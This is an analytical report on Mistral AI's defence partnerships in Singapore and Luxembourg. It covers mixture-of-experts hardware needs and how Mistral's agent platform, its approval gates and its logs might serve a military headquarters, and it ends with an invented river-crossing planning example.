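Singapore's defence ministry, MINDEF, made the first contact with Mistral. Geoff Soon, who runs Mistral's sales in Asia-Pacific, recalled that the ministry's message went to spam and that someone then phoned to ask the company to take it seriously. *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’* (Ang, 2026) dates the relationship to 2024. Soon recalled that Mistral had 20 people and was six months old at the time, which would put the message closer to the end of 2023.

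Singapore's MINDEF, DSTA and DSO made their first public agreement with Mistral in March 2025, about two weeks after Mistral signed its research protocol with the French defence AI agency. Defensemirror.com reported the agreement on 20 March in *Singapore’s Defence Ministry Partners with France’s Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI* (2025).

According to the announcement carried by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the partners would fine-tune Mistral's existing models and develop a new mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of itself for each piece of text. AI Singapore, the national AI research programme, would help adapt the new model to local conditions. The armed forces wanted support with "sense-making" (working out what is happening from many scattered reports) and with decisions in areas such as mission planning.

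Gayle Chan, a deputy chief executive of DSTA, said planners have to analyse vast amounts of data under severe time pressure. The partners said staff would find relevant information more easily and commanders would have better support for their decisions, which is a fairly modest use. They did not mention choosing targets or controlling weapons.

They did call it critical that the models could run on-premises in "internet-separated" environments, which have no connection to the internet. The armed forces therefore can't use Mistral's hosted service or rent extra computing power on a busy day, so a model that answers more questions on the same hardware is worth more to them than to an ordinary company.

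Thirteen months later, Mistral (2026) described the work in almost the same words. The main change was that it now mentioned new mixture-of-experts "models", plural.

### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A language model processes text one token at a time, passing each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary "dense" model, every weight in those layers is used for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them.

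A small network called the router makes the choice. It scores every expert for the token at hand, keeps the few with the highest scores and converts those scores into shares that add up to one. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their results according to the shares. If the router picks two experts, A and B, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the output for a token x is:

output = 0.7 × A(x) + 0.3 × B(x)

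The next layer has its own router and its own experts, and chooses again.

The word "expert" can mislead because the division of labour develops while the router and the experts are trained together, and it is often hard to describe in human terms. Engineers do not assign one expert to Malay and another to naval logistics.

Training is also harder than for a dense model. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts early on, those experts improve faster, so the router sends them even more and the others learn almost nothing. Developers have to make the router spread tokens more evenly without sending them to unsuitable experts. They also have to distribute the experts over many processors and move tokens between them quickly. Researchers have published remedies for both problems, but finding settings that work in a large and expensive training run takes experience that DSO lacked.

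### What the design means for a ministry's servers

DSO has not published the size of its model, so this section uses Mistral's flagship as an example. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active for each token, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), which took the numbers from the technical documentation. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives about 52 billion active weights, based on the model card that accompanies the files. The two counts may differ because one leaves out some supporting parts of the model.

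By the lower count, the model uses 4.7 percent of its weights for each token. The model card lists 128 experts, and the model uses four of them for any given token, plus one shared expert for every token. Four out of 128 is only 3.1 percent, so the remaining active weights must belong to parts that are always in use. If the 128 experts are all the same size, they hold about 1,033 billion weights in total, of which each token uses about 32 billion. The parts used for every token, including the shared expert, hold the other 17 billion active weights.

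A processor does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active weight, so Large 4 needs about 98 billion operations per token. A dense model with 1.05 trillion weights would need 2.1 trillion, about 21 times as many.

This saving does not extend to memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token and the server has to keep all of them ready. Verdent's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide to the previous flagship, makes the same point about that model. At one byte per weight, Large 4 takes up about 1,050 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common processor for this work, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would need eight of them and leave only 78 gigabytes for users' text. News.at reports that all the examples on the model card use eight processors. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the total to about 525 gigabytes, and Mistral provides a compressed version for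 Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

A ministry with less hardware could choose a smaller model, such as Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion weights, 6 billion of them active, and uses four of its 128 experts per token. It runs on two H200 processors, according to *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A compressed version fits on one B200, a newer processor, if users accept a shorter limit on the text it can consider. The previous flagship, Large 3, fits on one server of H200s, and Mistral offers a compressed version for servers with older chips.

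| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Share active | Memory at one byte per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5.0% | 119 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% | 675 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 49 billion | 4.7% | 1,050 GB |

In practice Large 4 would run less than 21 times faster than a dense model of the same size, because servers usually process many people's tokens at once and different tokens need different experts. If 64 tokens pass through a layer together and every expert is equally likely to be chosen, they will use about 111 of the 128 experts. The server then has to fetch most of the layer's weights from memory, although it still does far less arithmetic than a dense model would require. Verdent also warns that moving data between processors takes time, and advises customers to test a model with the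 number of users they expect.

For an isolated military network, the design requires buying a lot of memory upfront but lets the same processors serve more staff. Adjusting all the weights on a ministry's own data can take several times the memory needed to run the model, because the computers must also store how each weight should change.

### Why DSO wanted to train its own

DSO has more than 1,800 engineers and scientists and works on capabilities for Singapore's national security. The fullest account of its project is Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI*, a customer story that quotes DSO's lead researcher at length. Mistral wrote it to attract other customers, so it is better evidence for what Mistral and DSO did than for how well the result works.

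The researcher, Chieu Hai Leong, leads DSO's work on language models. He said DSO's strategy had always been to develop the ability to train such models "from the ground up". DSO wanted AI that it could install on the premises of the organisations it serves, and that would keep working whatever happened to an outside vendor or supply chain.

It could have saved work by starting from an existing model. Ang reports that AI Singapore built its latest regional language model, SEA-LION, on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Building on an existing model saves most of the cost of training, but the new owner inherits the maker's choices, including a great deal of training text that the new owner cannot inspect. A laboratory that starts from scratch can choose the text itself. This seems a good reason for a defence laboratory to avoid a foreign base model, though the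 reason Chieu gave was self-reliance.

DSO's team had already trained its own models and followed open research for years. It had concluded that mixture-of-experts designs would be critical to the next generation of models, but it had not built one at scale. Mistral had done so and was already running such models for customers. Chieu said DSO chose Mistral because of this record.

### How DSO and Mistral built the model

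Engineers from both organisations shared a development environment, so they could see the same code and experiments and respond to each other quickly. They used Mistral's software for developing models, which the company later built into Forge, a system it sells to customers who want to train custom models from start to finish. Mistral advertises the DSO model as "built on Forge", but the company also says the project began with the earlier tools.

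Those tools are close to the ones Mistral uses itself. When it announced Large 4, its flagship model, Mistral said it had trained the model in the same environment it offers customers through Forge. DSO's engineers therefore probably learned methods close to the company's own, rather than a simplified version for clients.

The training data included language content obtained through AI Singapore. Mistral mentions no military data. Singapore would have reason to keep secret data out of an environment open to a foreign company's engineers, so the partners may well have trained the model on ordinary text and left DSO to add sensitive material later on its own network.

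Chieu stressed what his team learned. He said that in this field "what gets published often lags behind what actually works in practice". Working beside Mistral's staff gave DSO direct access to methods that had already succeeded and spared it some failed experiments, which can waste weeks of computing time in large training runs.

Mistral reports that the finished model delivered "leading performance in its class" on benchmarks for Southeast Asian languages. It gives no scores and does not name the benchmarks, the competing models or its own model's size. The "class" could include very few models. Good scores would mainly show that the model handles the region's languages, which is useful for reading reports but is a different skill from planning a mission.

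The company's other claim, that the model met the performance threshold for DSO's operational uses, may be more informative. DSO has the staff to test this and would bear the consequences of a bad decision. But it hasn't published the threshold, and a model can pass such a test without being used in a headquarters.

It is also unclear how independent DSO has become. With the weights, DSO could keep running this model, but to train a successor it would also need the training software, or a good replacement, and the right to keep using it. Mistral says the project enabled DSO to build more on its own, but does not describe the licence terms or say who owns the new model.

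DSO has in any case gone back to Mistral for a second phase, in which the two are trying to build small reasoning models for autonomous systems in the field, a goal Chieu called "ambitious". A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which tends to improve its answers to hard problems but produces more tokens and so takes more time and energy, both of which are scarce on a small machine. The mixture-of-experts design is also less attractive there, because the machine would need enough memory for all the experts even though it used only a few at a time. The lessons of the first phase may therefore help DSO less in the second than Mistral's account of steady progress implies.

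### DSTA's agreements on agents and drones

*DSTA and Mistral expand collaboration on AI agents and drone navigation* announced two further areas of joint work. It was online by 18 June 2026 but may be a little older. The agreements may therefore have come too late to be among the "active contracts" that AFP reported on 28 May, though the DSO project could explain that description without them.

One area is AI agents. The partners will research how to make them reliable and how to "evaluate, monitor and govern" them, according to *DSTA and MISTRAL expand collaboration to develop AI agents*, published by the French chamber of commerce in Singapore.

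The work on evaluation and monitoring may prove as valuable as the agents. Small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 20-step task without error only about two times in three. A buyer therefore has to check the steps as well as the final answer, and someone has to notice when an agent goes wrong during a task. If DSTA learns to do this with Mistral, it can presumably apply the same methods to other companies' agents.

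The second area is drone navigation. DSTA and Mistral will explore how to develop and fine-tune vision-language models, which take in camera images together with written instructions, to help drones interpret their surroundings better. The wording is cautious, and the partners named no aircraft, trial or delivery date. They also did not explain how this project relates to DSO's small models for autonomous systems, with which it could easily overlap.

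DSTA will contribute knowledge of defence, practical problems to work on, engineers and operational data, while Mistral will contribute its research and models. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the account of DSO's model mentions operational data. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter also quoted Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, as saying that the company would "deploy" its "fully integrated AI stack" with DSTA. This goes beyond the research plans and suggests that DSTA may also be taking some of Mistral's products, but he did not name them.

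DSTA has other companies to turn to if Mistral's models perform poorly on drones. In March 2025, DSTA and Singapore's air force agreed with Anduril, an American defence company, to test software that lets crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, starting with a year of simulations. In February 2026, DSTA and the air force expanded a partnership with another American company, Shield AI, to put its autonomy software into a wider range of drones, according to EDR Magazine's *The RSAF, DSTA and SHIELD AI expand partnership* (2026). Shephard Media's *Singapore’s DSTA seeks wider partnerships to advance robotics and AI capabilities* reports that DSTA has also introduced block contracts that give it more flexibility across several suppliers.

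### Civil agreements that resemble military ones

Mistral has another government customer in Singapore, the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which is easy to confuse with the armed forces. HTX develops public safety technology under the Ministry of Home Affairs. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Mistral in November 2025 and a master agreement on 28 April 2026.

HTX (2026) says it will work with Mistral on AI for robots, turning raw video into useful intelligence, and using AI agents for cyber defence. The two had already worked together on Phoenix, HTX's series of models, and on AI safety tests in Singapore. Mistral will also supply infrastructure for running and fine-tuning models and a toolkit for developers. HTX has named more of what it will receive than the defence agencies have.

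Some of this work is technically similar to the military research. Under the earlier memorandum, HTX wanted robots that follow spoken or written commands in plain language and find their way through unfamiliar urban areas. Mistral's engineers could presumably apply general lessons from one customer's work to the other's. But HTX is a civilian agency, so its payments should not count towards an estimate of what Singapore's armed forces pay.

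So far, Mistral's agreements with Singaporean companies provide little evidence of military purchases. ST Engineering makes arms, but its memorandum with Mistral concerns AGIL Trust, a product that detects deepfakes and misinformation, according to FCC Singapore's *ST Engineering Expands Collaboration with Mistral AI to Enhance AGIL® Trust Capabilities*. The telecoms group Singtel plans to develop uses for Mistral's models on its cloud service for several sectors, and Frontier Enterprise's *Mistral AI revs up expansion in Singapore with local partners* lists defence among them. Singtel's memorandum states an intention and does not show that the armed forces have ordered anything through the company.

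### How the deal differs from the French one

According to *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems*, France's framework agreement gives the whole armed forces ministry access to Mistral's products and engineers. In Singapore, two technical organisations work with Mistral on specific research problems, and one of them, DSO, wanted to acquire the company's skills. No agreement made public so far gives Singapore's whole defence establishment a comparable right to place orders.

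France's and Singapore's arrangements with Mistral differ in emphasis. France also does joint research with Mistral, and Singapore also fine-tunes Mistral's existing models. But within ten months France moved from a research protocol to a contract for ordering products, while Singapore's later announcements mostly added more research.

Mistral probably earns money from joint research only while a project lasts, whereas a software licence can bring in a fee every year. DSO also learns from Mistral as they work together, so it may need less help with the next project. The second phase suggests that this has not hurt business yet, since DSO wanted Mistral's help with a harder problem immediately after finishing the first model.

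This kind of work also needs staff nearby. Mistral opened an office in Singapore a few weeks before the March 2025 agreement, and in November 2026 it made the city its Asia-Pacific headquarters. The company plans to double its regional staff to 200 by 2027. Soon told Ang that more than 70 percent of the Singapore team were scientists or engineers who work directly with customers. The office will also develop models for the region's public sector and for robotics, so DSO and DSTA may be able to work with a local research team instead of one in Paris.

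## What has Luxembourg bought?

Luxembourg has bought AI tools for its armed forces under a contract that its defence minister signed with Mistral in June 2025. When the government announced the contract, it did not disclose the price, length or military use. The best public clue to that use came in March 2026, when Mensch said the defence work was in "cyber". The government has disclosed more about its civilian purchases from Mistral. It has set aside €40 million for the partnership as a whole, and in September 2026 it bought €10 million of the company's shares.

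### The contract inside the partnership

On 17 June 2025, Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, and several of his ministers signed a strategic partnership with Mistral. Most of it is civilian. According to the Luxembourg Government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025), Mistral would open offices in the country, work with public research institutes and help the state build digital services.

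According to the release's only sentence on the military, the defence minister, Yuriko Backes, signed a contract with Mistral as part of the partnership, so that the company and the armed forces could work closely to "further integrate" AI tools into the forces' activities. "Further" may mean that the army already had some AI tools, or it may just be press-release language. The "activities" could be anything from administrative work to field operations.

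The government also said that everything supplied under the partnership would run on site and that sensitive data would stay under the state's exclusive control, though hosting alone does not determine who controls a system. It did not say which site the army would use. The choice matters because the defence directorate reportedly already relies on American cloud technology. In April, a deputy cited a report by the Future of Technology Institute in a question to Luxembourg's parliament (Chambre des Députés, 2026). The report rated the country's defence cloud "medium risk" because it uses Google's technology through a provider called Clarence. If the army runs its Mistral tools on that cloud, the French model will be running on American software.

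According to AFP, the contract was still active in May 2026, nearly a year after it was signed. A month earlier, Mistral AI's *Government of Luxembourg integrates AI solutions across government operations* (2026) stated that the contract "will facilitate" the use of advanced AI tools and improve the forces' "operational capabilities". The government had not used the word "operational". Mistral may have used the future tense because it had delivered little in ten months, or because its staff reworked the 2025 release, which the text follows closely.

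### What "cyber" could mean

Mensch appeared with Frieden at a press conference in March 2026 to launch AI4LUX, a national AI campaign. After describing the civilian projects, he added that Mistral was also working with Luxembourg's defence "am Beräich Cyber" (in the field of cyber), according to *KI-Projet vu Regierung*, a report by the Luxembourg broadcaster RTL. The report includes no further details from him about the defence work.

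Luxembourg's defence has its own security operations centre and a military computer emergency response team, MILCERT. When data leaks from an outside supplier, these teams contact the supplier and other emergency teams to find out as quickly as possible whether the leak includes defence data, according to a government answer published in May (Chambre des Députés, 2026). A language model could help them read logs, sort warnings or summarise reports from other countries. The government's answer does not mention Mistral, so this is only a plausible use, but Airbus listed similar help with cyber investigations among its own possible uses.

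"Cyber" could also mean looking for weaknesses in the army's own software. Mensch told French deputies in May that new models can find software vulnerabilities and automate parts of an attack, according to Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine. He seems to have meant that the French army could not let Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, scan its code, though Paperjam's English version of the remark is garbled. Luxembourg would have a similar reason to prefer a model on its own servers. Nothing public suggests that it has bought tools for attacking other countries' networks.

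### How much AI can a small army use?

Luxembourg's army is one of the smallest in NATO, with roughly a thousand people and no navy or fighter jets. That limits what it is likely to spend on software licences.

Mensch told the deputies that a dedicated, permanently available AI assistant costs about €10,000 a year per employee, so one for everybody in the army would cost about €10 million a year, or 13 to 20 percent of Mistral's estimated defence revenue in May. The real bill is probably much smaller. Mensch seems to have based his figure on Mistral's own staff, including engineers who now leave most of their coding to agents, and few soldiers would use AI that heavily. His figure also appears to include computing power, which a customer with its own servers largely pays for separately. Custom development is the main thing that would raise the bill, because a special tool costs about the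 same to build for fifty users as for fifty thousand.

Mistral Small 4 runs on two H200 processors, so a single server could probably handle much of the army's office work. Translation would be an obvious use, since the army works in several languages at home and in English with its allies, but neither the government nor Mistral has mentioned it.

The government's wider defence plans leave room for more ambitious uses. On 26 March 2026, Backes and the economy minister, Lex Delles, presented a strategy for the defence industry. It includes a campus for defence companies on the Liberty Steel site in Dudelange and an investment fund for the sector, according to RTL's *Defense-Campus zu Diddeleng, Innovatioun-Pipeline a méi*. In a later answer to parliament (Chambre des Députés, *Question parlementaire n° 3997*, 2026), ministers listed autonomous systems, cybersecurity, data and AI among the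 priorities. They said they had chosen these areas after analysing the army's needs and market demand.

The strategy is meant to help companies in Luxembourg develop and sell defence products. It does not show that the army has ordered an autonomous system, from Mistral or anyone else. But Mistral agreed to open an office in the country and work with local companies on civilian AI, so if the army later wanted something similar, Mistral would be well placed to supply it.

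Luxembourg is also tying its forces more closely to those of its neighbours. Its defence directorate is buying Griffon and Jaguar armoured vehicles and has an industrial partnership with their maker, KNDS France. In 2026 France and Luxembourg signed a letter of intent on defence industry cooperation, with cyber among four priority areas, according to RTL's *Kooperatioun bei Verdeedegung*. The French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, stressed that the two countries' forces must be able to act together.

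Having the same AI supplier as France could make that easier, for example if both armies' tools use the same formats for reports. But Luxembourg could not use any model trained on France's national secrets, and it has far less military data than France for adapting its own copy.

### The civilian rollout

The government has disclosed much more about what its civil service is getting. In March 2026 it announced that Mistral's software was running on site and that all civil servants would have a chatbot within weeks. They would be able to use it with sensitive information and build personal agents for routine tasks, according to the Luxembourg Government's *Kickoff of the national campaign on artificial intelligence "AI4LUX"* (2026). Mistral is also helping to build a chatbot for Legilux, the state's legal website, to answer questions about the law from citizens and companies. RTL also reports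 projects on the labour market, climate and weather, and paperwork for doctors.

RTL reports that the partnership lasts three years, with an option to extend it to five, and that the government is providing €40 million. Spread evenly over three years, that is about €13 million a year. Most of the money pays for licences and support, according to Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026).

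This is a lot for Mistral, and Mensch told French deputies that Luxembourg's framework agreements were significant. His testimony implies that public customers outside France were paying at most about €51 million a year in May. If Luxembourg's payments are spread evenly, it could account for about a quarter of that, and the other customers, including Singapore's armed forces, would be paying at most about €38 million between them.

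RTL calls Luxembourg Mistral's first state customer, which is accurate only if it means the first government-wide deal, because Singapore's defence ministry had made an agreement with the company three months earlier. Frieden accepted that being first carried some risk, but said he felt proud rather than like a guinea pig.

RTL and Tageblatt both describe the €40 million as the cost of the partnership, so it is not the price of the military contract alone. Neither reports whether it includes that contract. Backes signed the contract as part of the partnership, which suggests that the figure includes it, but the defence ministry has its own budget and could be paying separately. If the €40 million does cover the army, the army's share is probably small, because the same money has to cover the entire civil service.

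Officials in the defence directorate may also use the civilian agreement for some defence work, since they are civil servants and should have access to the same chatbot as everyone else. Mistral might not count this use towards its defence revenue.

### A customer that owns shares

On 8 September 2026, Luxembourg's finance ministry announced on Facebook that the state was investing €10 million in Mistral's €3 billion funding round. The ministry said it wanted to contribute to greater technological sovereignty, according to Tageblatt.

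At a valuation of more than €21 billion, Luxembourg's €10 million buys less than 0.05 percent of Mistral, which makes almost no difference to who controls the company. In *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier*, FrenchWeb calculates that all the investors in the round together received less than 14.3 percent, assuming that Mistral issued new shares for the full €3 billion. FrenchWeb notes that Mistral has not said whether part of the money went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares.

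Luxembourg has a financial interest in Mistral, a company it may have to compare with rival suppliers. If Luxembourg awarded Mistral another €10 million a year in business, and investors valued the company at 21 times its annualised revenue, roughly as they did in September, the contract would add €210 million to Mistral's value. Luxembourg's share of that gain would be about €100,000, far too little to justify choosing a worse or more expensive product.

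The stake does not exempt the government from competitive tendering either. EU law allows a public body to award work directly to a company it controls much as it controls its own departments. A 0.05 percent holding in a company with many private investors gives the government far less control than that. Contracts involving military secrets can qualify for separate exemptions, which do not depend on owning shares.

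Political commitment seems a bigger problem for fair competition than the prospect of profit. Frieden has presented Mistral as central to his plan to make Luxembourg a leader in using AI, and the state has now backed the company as a customer and an investor. Officials may find it hard to report that the software performs badly, and competitors may decide that bidding isn't worth the effort. The finance ministry announced the investment while other ministries signed the partnership, which helps a little, but they all belong to the same government.

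In a speech at the Brussels Economic Forum in May, Frieden (2026) defended using public contracts to strengthen European suppliers. He praised a European Commission cloud tender that had selected Mistral and several other companies, and spoke of "creating demand that in turn drives supply". On this view, buying from a company and investing in it serve the same policy. This is reasonable as industrial policy, but an army also needs to know that it can drop a supplier whose product does not work.

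The finance ministry's explanation, as Tageblatt reports it, does not address this double role. In March, before the state had bought any shares, Frieden said he expected no financial return from the €40 million partnership, and spoke instead of better public services and economic progress.

### Parliament asks about red lines

In July 2026 the deputy Sam Tanson asked the government about ethical rules for new military capabilities (question no. 4451, Chambre des Députés, 2026). Tanson cited a press interview in which Backes said she had no "concrete list of red lines" for weapons that Luxembourg should never produce. Backes had also said that she was not working on an ethics council and that the coalition agreement did not provide for one.

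The Chambre des Députés (2026) published a motion on the same day, 14 July, that linked the issue more directly to AI. The motion listed lethal autonomous weapons and some AI-based technologies, alongside chemical and biological weapons, as subjects of major international debate.

Three days later, Backes (2026) wrote in *Question parlementaire n° 4451* that the matter also fell to the foreign minister and asked a colleague to inform Tanson. Her letter did not address the substance of the question.

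The interview concerned weapons made in Luxembourg, and neither the letter nor the published passages of the question and motion mention Mistral. Cyber defence and office work would raise few of the same concerns. But the June 2025 release describes the army's contract too broadly to exclude other uses, and if Backes's position has not changed, Luxembourg has no list of red lines that would exclude them either.

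## How do Mistral's agents help a military headquarters?

Mistral's agents can search, translate and compare the reports that reach a headquarters, and draft answers for the staff to check. Mensch says this is very useful to armies, but no detailed public account describes a French, Singaporean or Luxembourg headquarters using them in an operation. Mistral's documentation for ordinary customers explains how the software works, and armies presumably get much the same product.

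### What the products are called in late 2026

Vibe is Mistral's ready-made assistant for office work and programming. Developers build their own agents in Studio, and administrators manage accounts and access in Admin, according to Mistral AI's *Platform overview*. Mistral AI's *Build your AI with Mistral* also lists Forge, a system for training custom models. A staff officer would probably work in Vibe or in an application the ministry's engineers built with Studio.

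Mistral now tells developers to build new agents with its Agents SDK, a software kit in its Managed Agents service. Both are in public preview, so an update can still force customers to change their code. The documentation's first example uses Mistral Large 4, which came out about four months after Mensch praised the platform to AFP, so he was describing an earlier version.

### How an agent handles a request

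An agent is a language model plus a program that runs it, which Mistral calls the harness. The model only produces text and can't open a database itself. When it needs information, it writes a request to use a tool, such as a document search, and the harness runs the tool. Mistral AI's *Managed Agents* breaks the work into these steps:

1. A user sends a message.
2. The harness gives the conversation to the model.
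3. The model either answers or picks a tool.
4. The harness runs the tool and gives the result to the model.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model writes an answer, which the harness returns to the user.

The model chooses its next step after each result, even if it has written out a plan, so the loop has no separate planning stage. This suits questions where each step depends on what the last search found. For a job with fixed steps, such as compiling the same supply report every evening, Mistral recommends Workflows, in which a developer sets the order in advance. Armies do much of their staff work by set procedures, so they may well need both.

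Mistral's agents can use tools to search the web, run code and search a library of documents, according to Mistral AI's *Agents & Conversations*. Customers can also write their own tools, such as a function that looks up how much fuel a unit has in a logistics database. Connectors link the agent to systems the customer already has, such as email.

The document library uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. Such systems typically cut documents into passages and convert each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the question in the same way and fetch the passages with the most similar numbers. The model can cite these passages in its answer, so an officer can open the originals.

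This kind of search has two weaknesses that matter in a headquarters. It can return yesterday's fuel report instead of today's because the two read almost the same, so a developer has to add a rule that favours newer documents. If the search misses a passage, the model will write its answer without that passage, usually with no sign that anything is missing.

Developers can also limit how long the loop runs. An example in Mistral AI's *Durable agents* stops after ten calls to the model and returns whatever the agent has produced by then. An officer needs to know when this has happened, because an incomplete comparison can look complete.

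### When the agent has to ask permission

The developer decides which tools need a person's approval. When the model selects one of these, the software pauses and shows the person the tool and the details of its proposed use. If the person refuses, the tool doesn't run and the model answers without its result, according to Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop*. In one of Mistral's examples, an AI travel agent can check the weather without approval but needs approval to book a flight.

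In another example, closer to staff work, a bank's monitoring system flags a €9,800 transfer to a new account. The agent reads the customer's account history, the sanctions lists and news about the recipient on its own, then waits for an analyst's approval before it opens a case. A headquarters could likewise let agents read freely but require approval before they send or change anything.

This kind of approval covers the agent's actions but not its conclusions. If the agent misreads a report and puts the mistake in its summary, nothing triggers the software to pause. The officer will find the error only by opening the source.

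The default time limits also suit an office better than a headquarters. A deployed agent waits one hour for an approval. Its session, the stored record of its work, ends after 24 hours or after four hours without activity. A staff that works in shifts for weeks would have to raise these limits or start a new session each day.

### How agents pass work to one another

A developer can build several agents with narrow jobs, rather than one with every tool, and list which agents each may pass a conversation to. Mistral AI's *Handoffs* includes the log of an example from April 2025, in which a user asks a finance agent for the current US interest rate and the effect of compounding it over ten years. The finance agent passes the question to a web search agent, which finds a rate of 4.5 percent and passes the conversation to a calculator agent. The calculator agent returns $1,540.10 about 11 seconds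 after the first handoff.

That answer is wrong. The user had not given a sum to invest, so the agent assumed $1,000, and the correct result is:

$1,000 × 1.045¹⁰ = $1,552.97

The calculator agent had no tool for running code, so the language model did the arithmetic itself. Newer models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but a headquarters would still do better to have code calculate its fuel and timings. The log records the assumed $1,000, the formula and the result, so anyone can find the error by redoing the calculation.

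The example uses an older interface that Mistral will soon retire. The newer Agents SDK lets developers split a job among "child" agents. An army that built its agents on the older interface in 2025 will probably have to rebuild them eventually, though it may be able to keep the old software running for a while on its own network.

### Access rights and logs

An agent with access to every intelligence file could reveal secrets to anyone allowed to use it. It should therefore search only the documents that the person asking is cleared to read. Its summaries should also be classified at least as highly as the most secret document they draw on. The ministry has to set and enforce these rules, whoever supplies the software.

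Mistral AI says administrators can set access policies, limit web searches to approved sites, and have programs identify themselves with short-lived credentials instead of a stored password. In the older interface, a program can read only the conversations that belong to the creator of its access key. This protects privacy but could make it awkward for a night shift to take over from a day shift, unless the headquarters builds its own way to share the work.

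The session keeps every message, tool request and result. Once a customer deploys an agent through Studio, the software also records each call to the model or a tool in a trace of each turn. A separate audit log lists actions within the customer's organisation across Studio and Vibe. With these records, an investigator could see which reports the model had received before it made a claim, and who approved the action that followed. The records would be less useful for explaining why the model gave one report more weight than another.

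### Installing the platform on a closed network

In the "self-hosted" mode of Managed Agents, the customer runs the harness and the tools on its own servers, but Mistral AI still stores the session. The session contains every tool result, so passages from secret documents would leave the headquarters. A headquarters with no internet connection could not use this mode as documented.

An army would more likely install all of Studio on its own machines. Mistral AI's *Self-Deployment* tells customers who want this to contact the company. VentureBeat reports that customers can self-host the part of Studio that runs agents and workflows. The self-hosted version presumably stores sessions on the customer's servers, since self-hosting would otherwise have little point, but Mistral's public pages do not describe it in detail.

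A ministry with good engineers could also build a system itself by downloading a model's weights, running them with a program such as vLLM and connecting its own agent software. Mistral's kit can run an agent entirely inside the customer's program, with a model behind the customer's own gateway, but the session is lost when the program ends. Mistral also has a session type for on-premises use, but labels it experimental. The features that would help most during a long operation, such as crash recovery, are therefore the hardest to get this way.

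The French defence AI agency, AMIAD, has been building agents with open software from companies other than Mistral. It advertised for an engineer to start in November 2025 and build cybersecurity agents with tools such as LangGraph and smolagents (Civils de la Défense, *Ingénieur en IA agentique confirmé / sénior F/H*). The advertisement mentions document retrieval and automating internal work but not Mistral. AMIAD could put a Mistral model inside such an agent without using Mistral's platform.

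The hardware also limits where agents can run. Mistral planned compressed versions of Large 4 to run on four to eight Nvidia B200 or B300 processors, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. That many processors would be reasonable for a permanent headquarters but hard to power and cool in a tent. A brigade in the field would more likely use a smaller model, or send its questions to a larger headquarters while the link held.

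### An illustration: which battalion crosses the river first?

This example is invented to show how the parts fit together, and does not describe a reported deployment.

A French brigade has to move two battalions across a river. The light battalion has 48 vehicles and the heavy battalion has 75. Engineers expect to open a floating bridge at 05:00, and it can take one vehicle a minute. At 22:00 the evening before, a planning officer asks an agent which battalion should cross first. She wants a source for every fact and a list of any conflicting reports.

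A lead agent divides the work among three others.

| Agent | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Drone reports | Pictures and written reports in French from the brigade's own drones | The state of the roads and riverbanks, with the time of each sighting |
| Logistics | Each battalion's report on its vehicles and fuel, in French | A table showing which vehicles are ready to move |
| Intelligence | French notes, and English notes from an allied unit | A summary in French of anything that could affect the crossing |
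| Lead | The results from the other three agents | A draft recommendation with sources and a list of conflicts |

The intelligence agent finds two notes about when the operator of an upstream dam will release water. The French note gives the time as "6 heures" and the English one as 0400Z. The Z stands for Coordinated Universal Time, and local time is two hours ahead, so both notes mean 06:00 local time. If the agent overlooked the Z, it might report a conflict that does not exist, or take the earlier time and conclude that the river will rise before the bridge opens.

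The engineers will have to close the bridge when the dam releases the water. That leaves 60 minutes, enough for 60 vehicles to cross. The light battalion would be across by 05:48, but the heavy battalion would leave 15 vehicles behind, so the draft recommends sending the light battalion first.

The officer should not treat the two notes as independent confirmation, because the allied unit may have translated the French note. Any error in the original would then appear in both. Calling the dam's operator would settle the time better than searching the documents again.

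The reports on fuel conflict. At 18:00 the light battalion reported "refuelling complete 20:00", but a drone report from 20:30 shows its two fuel trucks stuck behind a flooded stretch of road. The battalion had reported a forecast as fact. The agent can put the two reports side by side and point out that the drone's is newer, but it can't tell whether another truck got through, so the officer has to phone the battalion.

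If she learns that only 24 of the light vehicles have fuel, the agent can suggest instead that those 24 cross first and 36 heavy vehicles use the remaining time. This uses all the available time on the bridge but splits both battalions, which the commander may find unacceptable. He may also know things that no document contains, for example that one battalion's drivers have barely slept for two days.

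So far the agents have found the relevant reports, translated and compared them, and done some basic calculations.

Battlefield coordination begins once the commander has decided. Suppose the light battalion gets the rest of its fuel during the night and he sends it first. The lead agent drafts movement instructions in French and English, checks that the two battalions will not be on the same road at the same time, and asks permission to send the instructions. At 03:30 the engineers report that the bridge will open half an hour late. The officer adds this to the session, and the agent works out that only 30 of the 48 light vehicles can now cross before the water comes, with two hours left for the staff to change the plan.

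A good staff could do all of this without AI. The agents' main advantage is speed, especially when one late report changes a dozen timings. They save much less time if the officer has to read every source in full to trust the answer, so a useful draft would highlight the few facts that could change her decision, which in this case are the time of the water release, the light battalion's fuel and the opening of the bridge.

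### How this differs from a command system or a weapon

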